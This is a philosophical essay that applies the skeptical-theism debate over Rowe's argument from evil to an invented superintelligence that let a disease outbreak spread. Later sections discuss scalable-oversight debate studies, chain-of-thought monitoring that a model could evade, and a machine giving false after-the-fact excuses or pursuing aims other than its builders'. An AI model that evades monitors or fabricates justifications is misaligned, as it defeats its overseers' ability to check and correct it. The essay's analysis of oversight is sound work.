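Skeptical theists can avoid some of this trouble. The God of Rowe's argument is wholly good by definition, so a believer need not infer his goodness from sunsets and recoveries from illness. The machine's defenders, however, still want to establish that it is good. Believers who argue from the world to God may face the same difficulty. Danaher cites the philosopher Rob Lovering, who holds that skeptical theism undermines every argument for God's existence, because each relies on some claim about what God would or would not do.

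### Could a machine explain evil to us?

*Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God* (Wallace 2025) considers whether AI could help with the problem of evil. It was a runner-up in an essay competition on how AI could change debates in the philosophy of religion, and was published in *Religious Studies*. Skeptical theists say we can't trace the world's causes and effects well enough to tell whether an evil is gratuitous. A superintelligence might be able to trace them for us, which would seem to offer a way around our ignorance of God's reasons.

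Robert Wallace argues that this would not help in the end, because the workings of any machine capable of it would probably be as opaque to us as the causal structure of the world, leaving us with two alien intelligences to understand instead of one.

This seems right about some explanations and too pessimistic about others. People can often check an answer without knowing how a machine reached it. If a machine finds two large numbers that multiply to give a third, anyone with a calculator can confirm it. If the machine in the outbreak case said that its medical teams had been saving flood victims, officials could check the duty rosters without understanding its thinking.

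But suppose a machine told us that the fawn's five days of agony had prevented something worse three centuries later. We could not check that, so we would have to trust the machine. Its accuracy on questions we can check would be some reason to do so, but a machine that aimed to mislead us might answer those accurately too.

Wallace thinks the deepest difficulty would remain anyway. He argues that for evils to be "defeated", we would need a "relational understanding" of why God permitted them, which seems beyond us and even our post-human descendants. He appears to mean something closer to understanding a person than to knowing a chain of causes. The families in the town might want to understand the machine in this way too, and rosters proving that the teams had saved more lives elsewhere might not help them do so. The inquiry might not need that understanding, since the rosters could be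 enough to show that the machine had a justifying reason available.

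## Would we see a greater mind's reason if it had one?

Officials can check the duty rosters once someone suggests that the medical teams were saving flood victims. If nobody suggests it, they have to think of it themselves. If they would rarely do so, their failure to find a reason is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Rowe and Wykstra agreed that failing to see God's reasons is evidence against God's existence only if we would probably see them, but they disagreed about whether we would.

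### Parents who plan ahead

In a passage that Russell and Wykstra quote, Wykstra compares God with a parent and us with a month-old baby, and he invites readers to choose another age or species if they think the gap is wider or narrower. He allows that a baby may dimly grasp some of its mother's purposes, but it won't grasp most of its parents' reasons for the pains they let it suffer. So he argues that for any one case of suffering, we would probably miss God's reason, even if we can see his reasons in a few other cases.

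Wykstra later added an argument about planning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. The more intelligent and capable parents are, the more they tend to plan for goods in their children's distant future. God has the greatest possible intelligence and ability, so many of the goods he plans for are probably too far off for us to see.

However, parents often have to wait because they lack power. A father saves for eighteen years to pay for university because he can't produce the money today. An all-powerful being would have to wait only if the good itself required a delay. The argument may therefore suit a machine better than it suits God. A superintelligence with limited vaccine might let a mild infection spread this year to save enough for a worse one it expects in ten years.

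### Rowe's reply of 1984

Rowe answered Wykstra in *Evil and the Theistic Hypothesis* (1984), which appeared in the same journal issue as Wykstra's paper. He took Wykstra to reason like this:

1. God's mind grasps goods that are beyond us.
2. So the goods for which God permits suffering are probably beyond us.
3. So much of the suffering in the world will probably appear to have no point.

Rowe accepted the first statement but not the step to the second. That step assumes either that the goods have not happened yet, or that they have happened and we still don't recognise them or their connection with the suffering. Rowe said that God's existence alone gives us no reason to believe either. A good that nobody can imagine in advance may be obvious once it arrives. Someone in 1800 might never have imagined recorded music, but would have noticed a gramophone playing.

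Rowe distinguished two kinds of theism to explain where he thought the extra assumption came from. "Restricted" theism is the view that an all-powerful, all-knowing, wholly good being exists. "Expanded" theism adds religious claims that don't follow from this, such as the Christian doctrines of the Trinity and the last judgement. In his 2006 account of the exchange, Rowe allows that someone who reads Saint Paul may conclude that the goods will arrive only at the end of the world, or in a form of existence we know nothing about. Such a person has some reason to expect God's purposes to be hidden. But Rowe aimed his argument at restricted theism, and he thought Wykstra had "unwittingly" changed the question. Wykstra denied adding anything and held that the hiddenness of God's purposes was already implicit in theism.

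It matters which of them is right because a claim added to protect a theory can make the theory less probable, as in the case of the secret agent from the Vatican. Russell and Wykstra's dialogue gives the example of a creationist who says God made a young world with the fossils already in place. The believer calls such a hypothesis "top-heavy" and agrees that theism would have the same problem if hidden purposes were such an addition.

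Rowe's 1984 reply claims only that we have no reason to think God's purposes would be hidden. Kraay points out that Rowe's argument requires a reason to think we would see them, and that Rowe eventually accepted this burden. In 2006 Rowe wrote that we have reason to think we would know the goods once they occur, because they involve those who suffered.

This is plausible for a patient who recovers and feels grateful for a painful operation. It is much less plausible for the fawn, since nobody saw it suffer and nobody would see any good that came to it. People can also enjoy a good without knowing what it depended on, just as a town may live in peace for fifty years and never learn which wartime decision spared it.

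### Moral depth

In the 1988 dialogue, the believer answers that Rowe overlooked the word "Creator" in Wykstra's paper. She asks her friends to imagine a good, all-knowing and very powerful being that did not make the universe but came upon it, as we did. It would know of goods thousands of years in the future. She grants that Rowe is right about such a being, because knowing of distant goods doesn't show that it permits present suffering for their sake.

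She argues that God is different because the universe itself came from his wisdom. She notes that around 1600 Francis Bacon thought experimenters could fully explain physical causes in about twenty years. Four centuries later, physicists are still working on them and have found quarks and other particles that nobody in Bacon's day could have imagined. The universe has great "physical depth". If God made it, she thinks, it very probably has "moral depth" too, so that many of the goods for which he permits suffering lie far below what we can observe.

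Her atheist friend wonders whether a God who cared about people would want them to understand his plans. Another weakness of the comparison with physics is that people have found useful causes without understanding the deeper physics behind them. Farmers knew that manure made crops grow long before anyone had heard of nitrogen. Likewise, a good could have deep foundations and still be easy to recognise as the reason for a permission.

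It is hard to say how probable moral depth is if God exists. But Rowe needs it to be less probable than shallowness, as some invented figures show. Suppose people would miss 99% of God's reasons in a morally deep world and only 5% in a shallow one. The overall chance of missing a reason is the average of the two figures, weighted by how probable each kind of world is. The last column again assumes that people never imagine a reason where there is none.

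| Probability that the world is morally deep, if God made it | Chance of missing a reason | Probability that there is no reason, starting from .5 |
|---|---|---|
| .9 | .896 | .527 |
| .5 | .520 | .658 |
| .2 | .238 | .808 |
| .065 | .111 | .900 |

To get an undecided person to .9, Rowe would need to show that a world made by God has at least a 93.5% chance of being shallow. Saying that theism gives us no reason to expect depth doesn't come close to showing this. But Wykstra also needs a strong claim, because if depth is only as likely as not, failing to see a reason is still modest evidence that there is none.

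### Does Wykstra have to show that God exists?

Bruce Russell, who supplied the atheist's arguments in the dialogue, thought Wykstra had begged the question. If you sniff some milk and smell nothing sour, that is no evidence that the milk is fresh if you have a cold. But a critic who wants to dismiss your evidence has to show that you *do* have a cold, not just that you would smell nothing if you had one. Russell argued that Wykstra, similarly, has shown only that we would miss the point of a tragedy *if God exists*, so he has to show that God exists.

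The believer replies with an analogy about a student who finds a manuscript in a dormitory and can't understand many of its sentences. A brilliant philosopher, Dr. Genius, may have written it for a handful of specialists. If she did, the student would expect to be baffled, so his bafflement is not evidence that someone else wrote it. He can say this without first proving that she is the author.

This answers the charge of begging the question, but it gives no reason to believe in Dr. Genius. The atheist makes the same complaint about God, and compares the hypothesis that he exists to the idea that pranksters at the zoo have painted a donkey to look like a zebra. Seeing a striped animal doesn't count against that idea, but unless we already have some reason to believe in the pranksters, we should think it's a zebra.

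With a machine, we would be closer to the case of the cold. The dialogue is only about God, but the people investigating the outbreak know that the machine exists and can test how much better it plans than they do. They can accept that some of its reasons may be hard to follow without assuming that it is good. But its intelligence doesn't show whether it has good reasons.

A superintelligence also resembles the being that "came upon" the universe much more than it resembles God. A machine did not lay the moral foundations of the world, so its defenders can't use the argument from moral depth. On the believer's own account, the machine's greater knowledge is not enough to show that its reasons would be hidden. However, a machine that had run disease control for twenty years might have designed the supply routes, the vaccination schedules and the rules that hospitals follow. Its reasons could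 then lie deep in a system it had built and nobody else understood.

### Physics, chess and an unmapped forest

William Alston, another leading skeptical theist, begins *The Inductive Argument from Evil and the Human Cognitive Condition* (1991) with two ordinary inferences. If you search your desk carefully and can't find a letter from Jones, you can conclude that it isn't there. But you can't conclude that a treatise on quantum mechanics is well done just because it seems so to you, if you don't know the subject. Alston thinks that judging a harm to be gratuitous is like judging the treatise. He did not want to rest his case on the comparison with babies or on a general rule like CORNEA.

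Alston stresses that a critic who says no reason justifies God in permitting some suffering has to rule out every possible reason. He imagines a man called Sam with a long and painful illness. Christians have sometimes seen suffering as punishment for sin, and Sam does not seem to have been a bad man. But we often know little about another person's motives and attitudes, so Alston thinks we can't rule out even punishment.

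The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes further analogies that Alston offered in 1996. A first-year physics student can't see why a theorist drew her conclusions, and someone with no training in art can't see why Picasso arranged the figures in *Guernica* as he did. A beginner at chess can't see why Garry Kasparov made a particular move. None of them should conclude that there was no good reason. Alston also compared Rowe with someone who has never left a forest and concludes that there is nothing beyond it.

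The encyclopedia objects that nobody expects Kasparov to explain his moves, whereas a loving God might be expected to explain himself. The analogies also leave out why we trust these experts. A beginner can't follow Kasparov's plan, but she can see that he keeps winning. If she knew nothing about him and watched him give away his queen, she would have little reason to assume that he had a plan. Similarly, a layman who can't tell whether the physics treatise is right or wrong needs something besides his own reading, such as successful experiments, before he relies on it.

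Alston also argued from intellectual progress. People have constantly discovered things their ancestors could not conceive of, so there are probably goods, and conditions for obtaining them, that we don't know about yet. Kraay thinks this is too general to support any conclusion about the fawn or the murdered child. It would be different, he says, if people had a long history of finding out that baffling evils were needed for some familiar good. He knows of no such history for God's permissions, though investigators could compile one for a machine's.

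### Reasons to think that we would know

Kraay looks for an argument that would give Rowe what he needs, and rejects each one he considers.

The philosopher Michael Tooley accepts that truths of physics or mathematics may stay hidden for ever, but doubts that moral truths can. He thinks no familiar property could be of great moral importance without ever having struck anyone as important, because a property matters morally only if believing that something has it can affect what people want to do. He adds that in the last few thousand years people have not discovered new kinds of good, but have gradually become better at responding to the kinds they already knew.

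Kraay replies that even if important properties can motivate people, it doesn't follow that people would notice them. He also reports the philosopher Daniel Howard-Snyder's objection that moral discoveries may come in rare bursts, in which case a few thousand years without one would not be surprising. Bergmann objects that we may have found all the goods we are ever likely to find without having found all there are. Kraay's last point, which seems the most important, is that even with a complete list of goods, we might not know how God's permitting a harm served any of them.

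Another argument relies on a moral restriction. Rowe and Tooley both suggest that it is normally wrong to let an innocent person suffer terribly for a good that person doesn't share in. If God respects this restriction, whatever justifies allowing a child's murder must benefit her, presumably after death. We know of no such benefit, so there probably is none. But as Kraay points out, that last step is another noseeum inference, so it can't be used to defend noseeum inferences.

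Michael Almeida and Graham Oppy support Rowe indirectly with a version of the objection that skeptical theism leads to moral paralysis. Kraay answers that a bystander who could save a child is entitled to believe that she should help, because she knows of no good that would justify standing by, has no good reason to believe that there is one, and has thought about it as carefully as she should. She doesn't also need to show that no unknown good would justify standing by.

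Kraay also rejects an argument from God's silence. He concludes that nobody has shown that we would probably know God's reasons, but he does not claim to have shown that we would probably miss them. So on his account, Rowe's inference lacks support, and Wykstra's comparison with a baby is also unproven.

The moral restriction could be more useful for a machine, because people could write it into law. If the law forbade the machine to sacrifice one town for the benefit of another, investigators would need to look only for benefits to the people of the harmed town, and would be more likely to notice one if it existed. If the law allowed the machine to send its teams wherever they would save the most lives, a legitimate reason might lie anywhere in the country.

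### Four ways to miss a reason

We fail to understand Alston's experts for different reasons. A beginner at chess knows that Kasparov wants to win and can see every piece, but doesn't see how a particular move helps. Someone looking at *Guernica* may not appreciate what the arrangement achieves. Skeptical theists and their critics draw similar distinctions, and together they suggest four things an observer might lack. The outbreak examples are invented.

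| What observers lack | How this could hide a reason for the outbreak | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| An idea of the good | The illness makes possible something valuable that nobody has ever thought of | Perhaps nothing, until the good arrives |
| A sense of its weight | They know that the machine left the decision to local officers, but underrate how much the country needs officers who can decide | Comparison with similar choices that people have thought through |
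| Facts | They don't know that a flood had struck the next province | Rosters, stock lists, weather records |
| The connection | They have all the records, but don't see that sending the teams would have left a port unguarded against a worse disease | Better models, more time, specialist help |

According to Kraay, Alston argued that we can't tell whether goods we know of but have never experienced are great enough to justify a given evil, because we have only a slight grasp of them. Wielenberg's *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony* (2025) illustrates how we could know of a good without seeing its connection to an evil. A small child might understand that her parent wants her to be healthy and still have no idea why the parent lets someone stick a needle in her arm.

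Rowe's argument from the goods we know of to all goods drew attention to the first row of the table. Alston thought this misleading. In his view, the main difficulty is inferring "there is no such way" from "we can't see any way in which God would be justified", and an unseen way might involve a good we already know of.

### What a machine built for people can hide

Neither Alston nor Kraay discusses machines, so this argument goes beyond what they say. God's defenders can appeal to goods that no human can conceive of, because nobody gave God his aims. The builders of a machine that runs disease control would presumably want it to keep people alive and healthy without taking too much of their freedom or money. These are familiar goods. If the machine permits an outbreak for the sake of something that no person could recognise as good, it is hard to see how it is serving the interests it was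 built to serve.

This makes an inconceivable justifying reason improbable but not impossible, since people's interests may include things they haven't thought of yet. Tooley's view of history gives some support for this improbability, even if it fails in God's case. Doctors in 1800 did not know how to save someone with a failing heart and could not have imagined a transplant, but they would have understood at once why anyone would want to survive.

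Training might also give the machine aims its builders did not intend, and it might value something that makes no sense to us. But its defenders could hardly cite that as a reason the outbreak was acceptable.

The machine's sense of how much different goods matter should also stay fairly close to ours, though it could still surprise us. Suppose it let 60 people die to remove a 1 in 500 chance of an epidemic that would kill 100,000. That is 200 expected deaths, so the decision may have been right, but investigators who consider the epidemic remote could easily fail to count it as a reason. They would at least know about the risk and could argue about it.

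Most of what a superintelligence could hide is facts and connections. Investigators can collect facts if someone has recorded them and the machine hasn't tampered with the records. Connections can be very hard to find even with complete records, because a long chain of causes gives investigators many chances to go wrong. If they would spot each link nine times out of ten, independently of the others, and must spot every link to see the reason, they would see the reason behind a ten-link chain only about 35% of the time.

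| Links in the chain | Chance of missing the reason |
|---|---|
| 1 | .100 |
| 3 | .271 |
| 5 | .410 |
| 10 | .651 |
| 20 | .878 |

If a reason depended on a chain of ten links, people would have to spot each link about 98.8% of the time to keep their chance of missing the reason down to one in nine. A machine that plans much further ahead than people do could therefore have many reasons that people would miss, even if it had only goals that people share.

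An important exception would be a machine built to do whatever is morally right and told to work this out for itself instead of following the moral views that people hold now. Bostrom discusses such a proposal in *Superintelligence*. If the machine understood morality better than we do, it might pursue goods that we can't conceive of or give familiar goods a weight that shocks us, and it would be doing what its builders asked. Wykstra's comparison with a baby would then keep much more of its original force. The inquiry would also find it much harder to tell moral insight from a fault in the machine's values.

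### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

Chess lets us study hidden connections almost in isolation. Both players know the aim and can see all the pieces, so if an expert can't see the point of a good move, she is missing the connection between the move and the aim.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether top chess players could learn from AlphaZero, a program far stronger than they are. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal workings for "concepts", patterns that influence which moves it chooses. They kept concepts that another AI system could learn from examples and that seemed to go beyond what human games contain, then chose positions in which each concept mattered.

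Four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions on their own. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than they had at the start.

Some of the best players in the world had been missing good moves, even though they could see the whole board and knew the aim of the game. After studying examples, they found more such moves. So a gap in ability can keep experts from seeing connections that they could later learn to see.

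The study had only four players, so it provides little evidence about the size of the effect, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. A more important limitation is that the researchers had dropped concepts that another AI system could not learn, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never pick up. A player can also find the right move without fully understanding why it is right. And because the researchers looked for positions that would be unfamiliar to people, the players' failures don't show how often a grandmaster would miss AlphaZero's reasons in an ordinary game, let alone how often an inquiry would miss a machine's reasons for letting a disease spread.

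### Measuring how often investigators would miss

To find out whether investigators would see a superintelligence's reason for permitting a harm, researchers would have to test them on similar decisions. They could assemble files on several hundred harms that the machine had permitted, some for justifying reasons that people later confirmed and others by mistake. They would remove the reasons and ask investigators to look for one in each file, without saying which harms were mistakes. The share of real reasons that the investigators missed would estimate their chance of missing one in a new case. The share of mistakes that they found a justification for would show how often they invent reasons.

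The number of files needed depends on how sure the investigators want to be. If they start out undecided, they would have to miss no more than one reason in nine to reach .9 confidence. Investigators who miss one in nine would have less than a 5% chance of finding all the reasons in 26 files, so a perfect score on 26 would be fairly good evidence that they miss fewer. To reach .99, they would have to miss no more than one in 99, and equally good evidence of that would take a perfect score on 296 files.

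The main danger, as in the AlphaZero study, is that the reasons people have already confirmed are likely to be the easier ones, so the test could make investigators look better than they are. To reduce this problem, the machine could deposit a sealed statement of its reasons whenever it permits a serious harm. Researchers could open the statements years later and keep the cases where events had confirmed the stated reasons, including those where nobody had guessed the reason. Some of the problem would remain, because people might be unable to confirm some true reasons even then.

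Researchers could also give the same investigators decisions made by planning systems of increasing ability and see how quickly the miss rate rises. If it went from 5% to 10% to 40%, nobody should assume that the rate would be low for a machine more capable than any of those tested. If it hardly rose, the comparison with a baby would look much less apt.

The conditions should match those of the real inquiry. Investigators who spend an afternoon on each file will miss more than a team with six months and full access to the rosters. Recording why they missed each reason would also be useful. If they mostly lacked facts, the government should keep better records and protect them from the machine. If they had the facts but failed to connect them, more records might only give them more to read, and they would need better tools for working out what would have happened if the machine had acted.

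## Does silence about a reason count as evidence that there is none?

The machine left the medical teams where they were and hasn't said why, although it could quickly write down its reason. Investigators have to search for that reason only because the machine hasn't told them, so they have to consider its silence as well as their own failure to find a reason.

Rowe came to think that God's silence strengthens the case against God's existence, and he used this point to answer Bergmann's doubts about Rowe's sample of goods.

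### A father on holiday

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Rowe's 2001 reply to Alston's comparison of God with Kasparov. Rowe agreed that we can't expect to know all the goods that God knows, but he argued that Kasparov has a good reason to hide his plan during a match, whereas God "isn't playing chess with our lives". People bear suffering better when they understand what it is for, so God would have a strong reason to tell them.

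In 2006 Rowe used Wykstra's parent analogy against him. A small child in hospital may not understand why her parents have left her with strangers who give her foul medicine. But loving parents do all they can to comfort her, and they don't use her stay as a chance to go on holiday. God, Rowe remarks, "has been on holiday for centuries". Many people, including victims of the Holocaust, have suffered horribly without any sense that God was with them.

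An essay published by IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology, gives a similar example. If a four-year-old had to lose a leg, a loving parent would explain why in words she could understand, even if the full medical reason was beyond her.

An agent who permits a harm can explain it, or give an assurance that there is a reason, or at least offer comfort. The parents of a one-month-old baby can only comfort her. Wykstra's comparison could therefore account for a missing explanation, but it doesn't account for missing comfort. (Rowe's argument from silence suits the murdered girl's family better than the fawn, which couldn't have understood an explanation from anyone.)

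Nick Trakakis, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, thinks Rowe's point undermines all of Alston's analogies. We have no reason to expect that life on a distant planet would make itself known to us. But Trakakis argues that if your own five-year-old suffered what the girl in Flint suffered, you would expect a perfectly loving being to tell you why, or at least to assure you that there was a reason.

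This suggests that we could meet Wykstra's condition without being able to work out God's reasons ourselves. A passenger on a platform may know nothing about signalling, but she can reasonably infer that her train hasn't been cancelled, because staff would have announced a cancellation. Similarly, if God would probably tell us his reasons, then we would probably know them, however far his mind exceeds ours.

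### Bergmann's answer

Skeptical theists reply by applying their doubts to the silence as well, an argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Bergmann. Presumably a loving God would stay silent while people suffer only if the silence served a greater good. But if we can't tell whether the suffering serves a good we don't know of, we can't tell whether the silence does either.

*Reply to Rowe*, by Bergmann and Daniel Howard-Snyder, makes a similar objection to Rowe's probability calculation. They say we are "in the dark" about how likely it is, if God exists, that no good we know of would justify him. They don't discuss silence, but by the same reasoning it counts against God's existence only if we have some idea how likely a loving God would be to keep silent.

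Rowe conceded that his appeal to love does not refute the skeptical theists. It remains logically possible that God would lose some greater good by comforting people.

Parents who let a baby cry so that she learns to fall asleep by herself, for example, would spoil the lesson if they went in to reassure her. Morris, in *Sleep Training, Day Care, and Swim Lessons*, offers counterexamples to Wielenberg's claim that a loving parent would never let a child feel abandoned during suffering that seems pointless to the child. She adds that a successful counterexample does not by itself provide a theology of suffering. Sleep training is also mild and brief, and the parents are in the next room. It shows that a loving parent can sometimes keep away, but it gives little reason to expect one to keep away from a child being tortured.

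### The cost of a second unseen reason

Bergmann's answer blocks any attempt to prove from the silence that God has no reason. But Rowe was arguing about probabilities, and the believer now needs God to have both a reason for permitting the suffering and a reason for saying nothing about it. The probability that he has both can't be higher than the probability that he has the first.

How much silence lowers the probability of a good reason for permitting harm depends on whether that reason would also justify the silence. A naval commander who leaves a convoy undefended to protect his codebreaking must also keep that reason from the sailors' families, so his silence needs no further justification. In Rowe's example of a child in hospital, the treatment requires her to be away from home but doesn't require her parents to ignore her. If they never visited or telephoned, they would need a separate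 justification.

Bergmann could say that we can't tell which of these cases God's silence resembles, and so can't tell whether to expect it. This is consistent, but it leaves him unable to predict much about how a good agent behaves. Jonbäck reports an argument by Bruce Russell that, for all a skeptical theist can say, God might deceive us for the sake of a greater good. If Russell is right, we couldn't rely even on an explanation from God, because God might have an unseen reason for giving a false one.

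It also becomes unclear what believers mean when they call God loving. We call people loving partly because we expect them to comfort those they love, and we would stop calling them loving if they never did. It seems reasonable to treat the silence as some evidence against a loving God, though nobody has shown how strong that evidence is.

### Asking the machine

Rowe and Bergmann were arguing only about God, so applying their dispute to the outbreak takes a further step. The machine may not love anyone, in which case Rowe's reason for expecting an explanation doesn't apply. But there is still reason to expect one, because the machine works for a government, which can require it to explain itself as it would a hospital director.

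The machine's silence is little evidence that it has no reason until somebody asks for one. It may make thousands of decisions a day, and nobody would read an explanation of each. If the inquiry formally asks why it let the infection spread and gets no answer, the logs can confirm that the machine received the question. Someone who prays for an explanation and hears nothing has no way to check whether the prayer was received.

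If the reason is too complicated for people to understand, as defenders might say, that better explains why the inquiry failed to find it than why the machine failed to give it. A machine that can plan a country's disease control should also be good at explaining things, and it could at least give the officials a simplified version, as a parent does for a four-year-old. A wider cognitive gap makes a failed search weaker evidence that there is no reason, but it need not weaken the evidence from silence as much.

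### Finding a reason and checking one

Checking a reason is often easier than finding it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions could learn from moves they had not found themselves. If the machine states its reason, investigators only have to decide whether it is true and good enough.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on ten research-level mathematics problems in February, and notes that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Even an answer written in ordinary prose can therefore require a specialist to check it.

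In August OpenAI announced that Astra, a later model, had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least ten years. This time OpenAI also released versions of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Quartz (2026), the proofs don't contain the word "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a step they haven't proved.

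*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's account of the work. In that account, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then wrote the Lean versions itself. A machine can write the certificate for its own proof because the checker accepts only valid steps, no matter who wrote them or why. People still have to make sure that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they care about. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

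No such checker exists for claims about human welfare. Suppose the machine's explanation is that sending the teams to the town would have led to more deaths elsewhere. The machine could derive this from assumptions about how fast the infection spreads and how many people the flood threatened, and Lean could confirm that the derivation is valid. But Lean couldn't confirm that the assumptions are true, or determine how to weigh a death in the town against three serious injuries in the next province.

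The inquiry could still check parts of the explanation. If the machine said the infection protects people against a deadlier strain, doctors could test the survivors' blood for antibodies. But much of the explanation would depend on what would have happened if the teams had gone to the town, which nobody can observe.

### Two machines and a judge

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested whether a debate between two AI systems helps people judge claims they can't check for themselves. Two language models defended different answers to a question about a long text. The judge couldn't read the text and saw only the arguments, which included quotations that a program had checked against the original. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Language models acting as judges were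 right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

These judges were at a disadvantage because they lacked information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also studied judges that had the same information as the debaters but were weaker models. They found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the text, but gave mixed results for the weaker judges who could. Debate might therefore help an inquiry that lacks the rosters more than one that has them but can't follow the connection.

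The 2025 study *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* is closer to the outbreak case. Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Those who followed a debate between two AI advisers were about ten percentage points more accurate than those who heard from only one. But the human judges were right only about 70% of the time.

The size of the gap matters too. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, estimates how often weaker models could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. With the stronger model 400 rating points ahead, a lead at which a chess player would expect to score about ten points out of eleven, the estimated success rate was about 52% in a debate game and below 14% in each of the others. A superintelligence's lead might be much larger.

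Suppose the inquiry were as accurate as Khan's human judges, and equally good at recognising true and false explanations. If it accepted the machine's explanation, someone who started out undecided should be .88 confident that the explanation was true. That would be useful, but Wykstra and Perrine require .99 for belief. The inquiry would also need a second system able and willing to argue against the machine. A copy of the machine would be able to, but if it shared the machine's aims, it might defend the same false story or argue only weakly against it.

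### When a good machine would keep quiet

A machine with a good reason for permitting something might also have a good reason not to state it. The explanation might be dangerous, reveal private information or defeat the purpose of the permission. The examples below are invented.

| Ground for silence | How it could apply to the outbreak | When the silence should end |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The explanation would tell terrorists which infections the country's tests fail to detect | When laboratories have better tests |
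| Privacy | The teams were treating people whose illness would cost them their jobs if it became known | When the patients consent, or someone removes the details that identify them |
| Spoiling the good | The machine was finding out whether local officers could manage without it, and they would act differently if they knew | When the trial is over |

In most cases, the machine could at least say which ground for silence applies. It could tell the families that an explanation would endanger other people, or that it will explain itself when a trial ends next spring. If it gave a date, they could check whether it kept its word.

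Sometimes even this would reveal too much. If the naval commander had told the families that an explanation would help the enemy, the enemy might have wondered what he was hiding. Intelligence agencies refuse to confirm or deny for this reason, but that answer protects a secret only if they also give it when there is no secret. The machine could similarly give a standard answer to every question of a certain kind, but it would then have to leave some harmless permissions unexplained.

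A machine with bad aims could also claim that an explanation would be dangerous, so the claim is worth something only if someone can check it. The government could appoint a small panel with security clearance to read the full explanation in a random sample of cases. If the claim was false in 10% of cases and the panel always recognised a false claim, a sample of 29 cases would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. But the panel might miss some false claims, for the same reasons that the inquiry might misjudge an explanation.

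A good superintelligence should therefore seldom have to withhold its reasons from everyone. It can tell a judge what it keeps from the newspapers, and it can withhold a patient's name while disclosing that a patient was involved. If it won't explain itself even to the panel, won't say which ground for secrecy applies and won't say when it will answer, its defenders have to explain each refusal.

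### Was it the real reason?

Suppose the machine answers that it kept the medical teams back because of the flood, and the rosters show that they saved more people there than they could have in the town. The permission then had a justifying reason, but the flood may not have been the machine's operative reason, the one that led it to hold the teams back. It may have searched the records for an excuse after the inquiry wrote to it.

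This matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to leave the machine in charge, because there may be no flood next time.

Investigators might look for the machine's actual reason in what it wrote while it was deciding. Many current AI models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misconduct. This record is more useful than an explanation written afterwards, but it isn't fully reliable. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, compared with earlier models.

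In its September 2026 safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says that models like this one could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions.

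Investigators in 2026 can learn something from a model's written reasoning, especially on hard tasks, but they can't assume that it shows everything. This might not carry over to a superintelligence. A more capable model may be able to do more without writing anything down, and deciding where to send medical teams might be one of its easier tasks. Its design could also make its reasoning harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's "looped" design, in which data passes repeatedly through the same parts of the model. They feared that other companies would take the technique further and eventually build models whose reasoning nobody could read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard.

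Investigators could also test the machine's stated reason by experiment, which is impossible with God. They could restore a copy of the machine as it was that autumn and give it the same reports with the flood removed. If the copy sends the teams to the town, the flood probably made the difference. If it still leaves them where they are, the flood was at most part of the reason. Investigators should repeat the test many times, since one run might be a fluke, and the copy must not detect that it is being tested.

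### A record of answers

To judge how much the machine's silence should count, investigators need to know how often it stays silent when it has a justifying reason. They could learn this from earlier harms where they later confirmed such a reason without relying on the machine's word. For each harm, they would record whether the machine explained itself when asked, how long it took, and, if it refused, whether the panel accepted its grounds for refusing.

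If the superintelligence had promptly explained nearly all of those permissions, its silence about the outbreak would be hard to reconcile with its having a good reason. If it had often refused to explain, and the panel had usually found that it had good grounds, one more refusal would be much weaker evidence that it had no good reason. The investigators should also ask about harms that they know it permitted by mistake. They would have some reason to believe its claim to have had a reason if it admitted those mistakes, but not if it justified every one.

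The record would have to include cases as serious as the outbreak, because a machine might explain small harms freely and keep quiet about large ones. The government should also require answers before anything goes wrong. If nobody had ever asked the machine to explain itself, the inquiry would have no earlier answers to compare with the machine's silence.

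## What a superintelligence's unexplained permission is evidence for

Rowe and Wykstra had few possibilities to consider when they argued about the fawn, because an all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good God can't make a mistake, lack the means to act or fail to care. If God exists, he had a justifying reason for letting the fawn suffer. The machine in the outbreak case could have made a mistake, lacked the means to act or not cared enough, so we have to consider those explanations as well as whether it had a justifying reason.

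### Four accounts of the outbreak

The inquiry could account for the machine's inaction in four ways:

- R, a justifying reason: the machine held back for the sake of something that made holding back acceptable.
- L, a limit on its power: it could not have stopped the infection, whatever its records suggest. The vaccine may have spoiled in storage, or its orders may never have reached the teams.
- M, a mistake: it was trying to serve people and got something wrong, such as how fast the infection would spread.
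- O, other aims: it was pursuing something that gave the people of the town little weight.

If L is true, the machine did not permit the outbreak in the strict sense, because an agent permits only what it could have prevented. But the town would have seen the same thing either way, so the inquiry still has to consider L.

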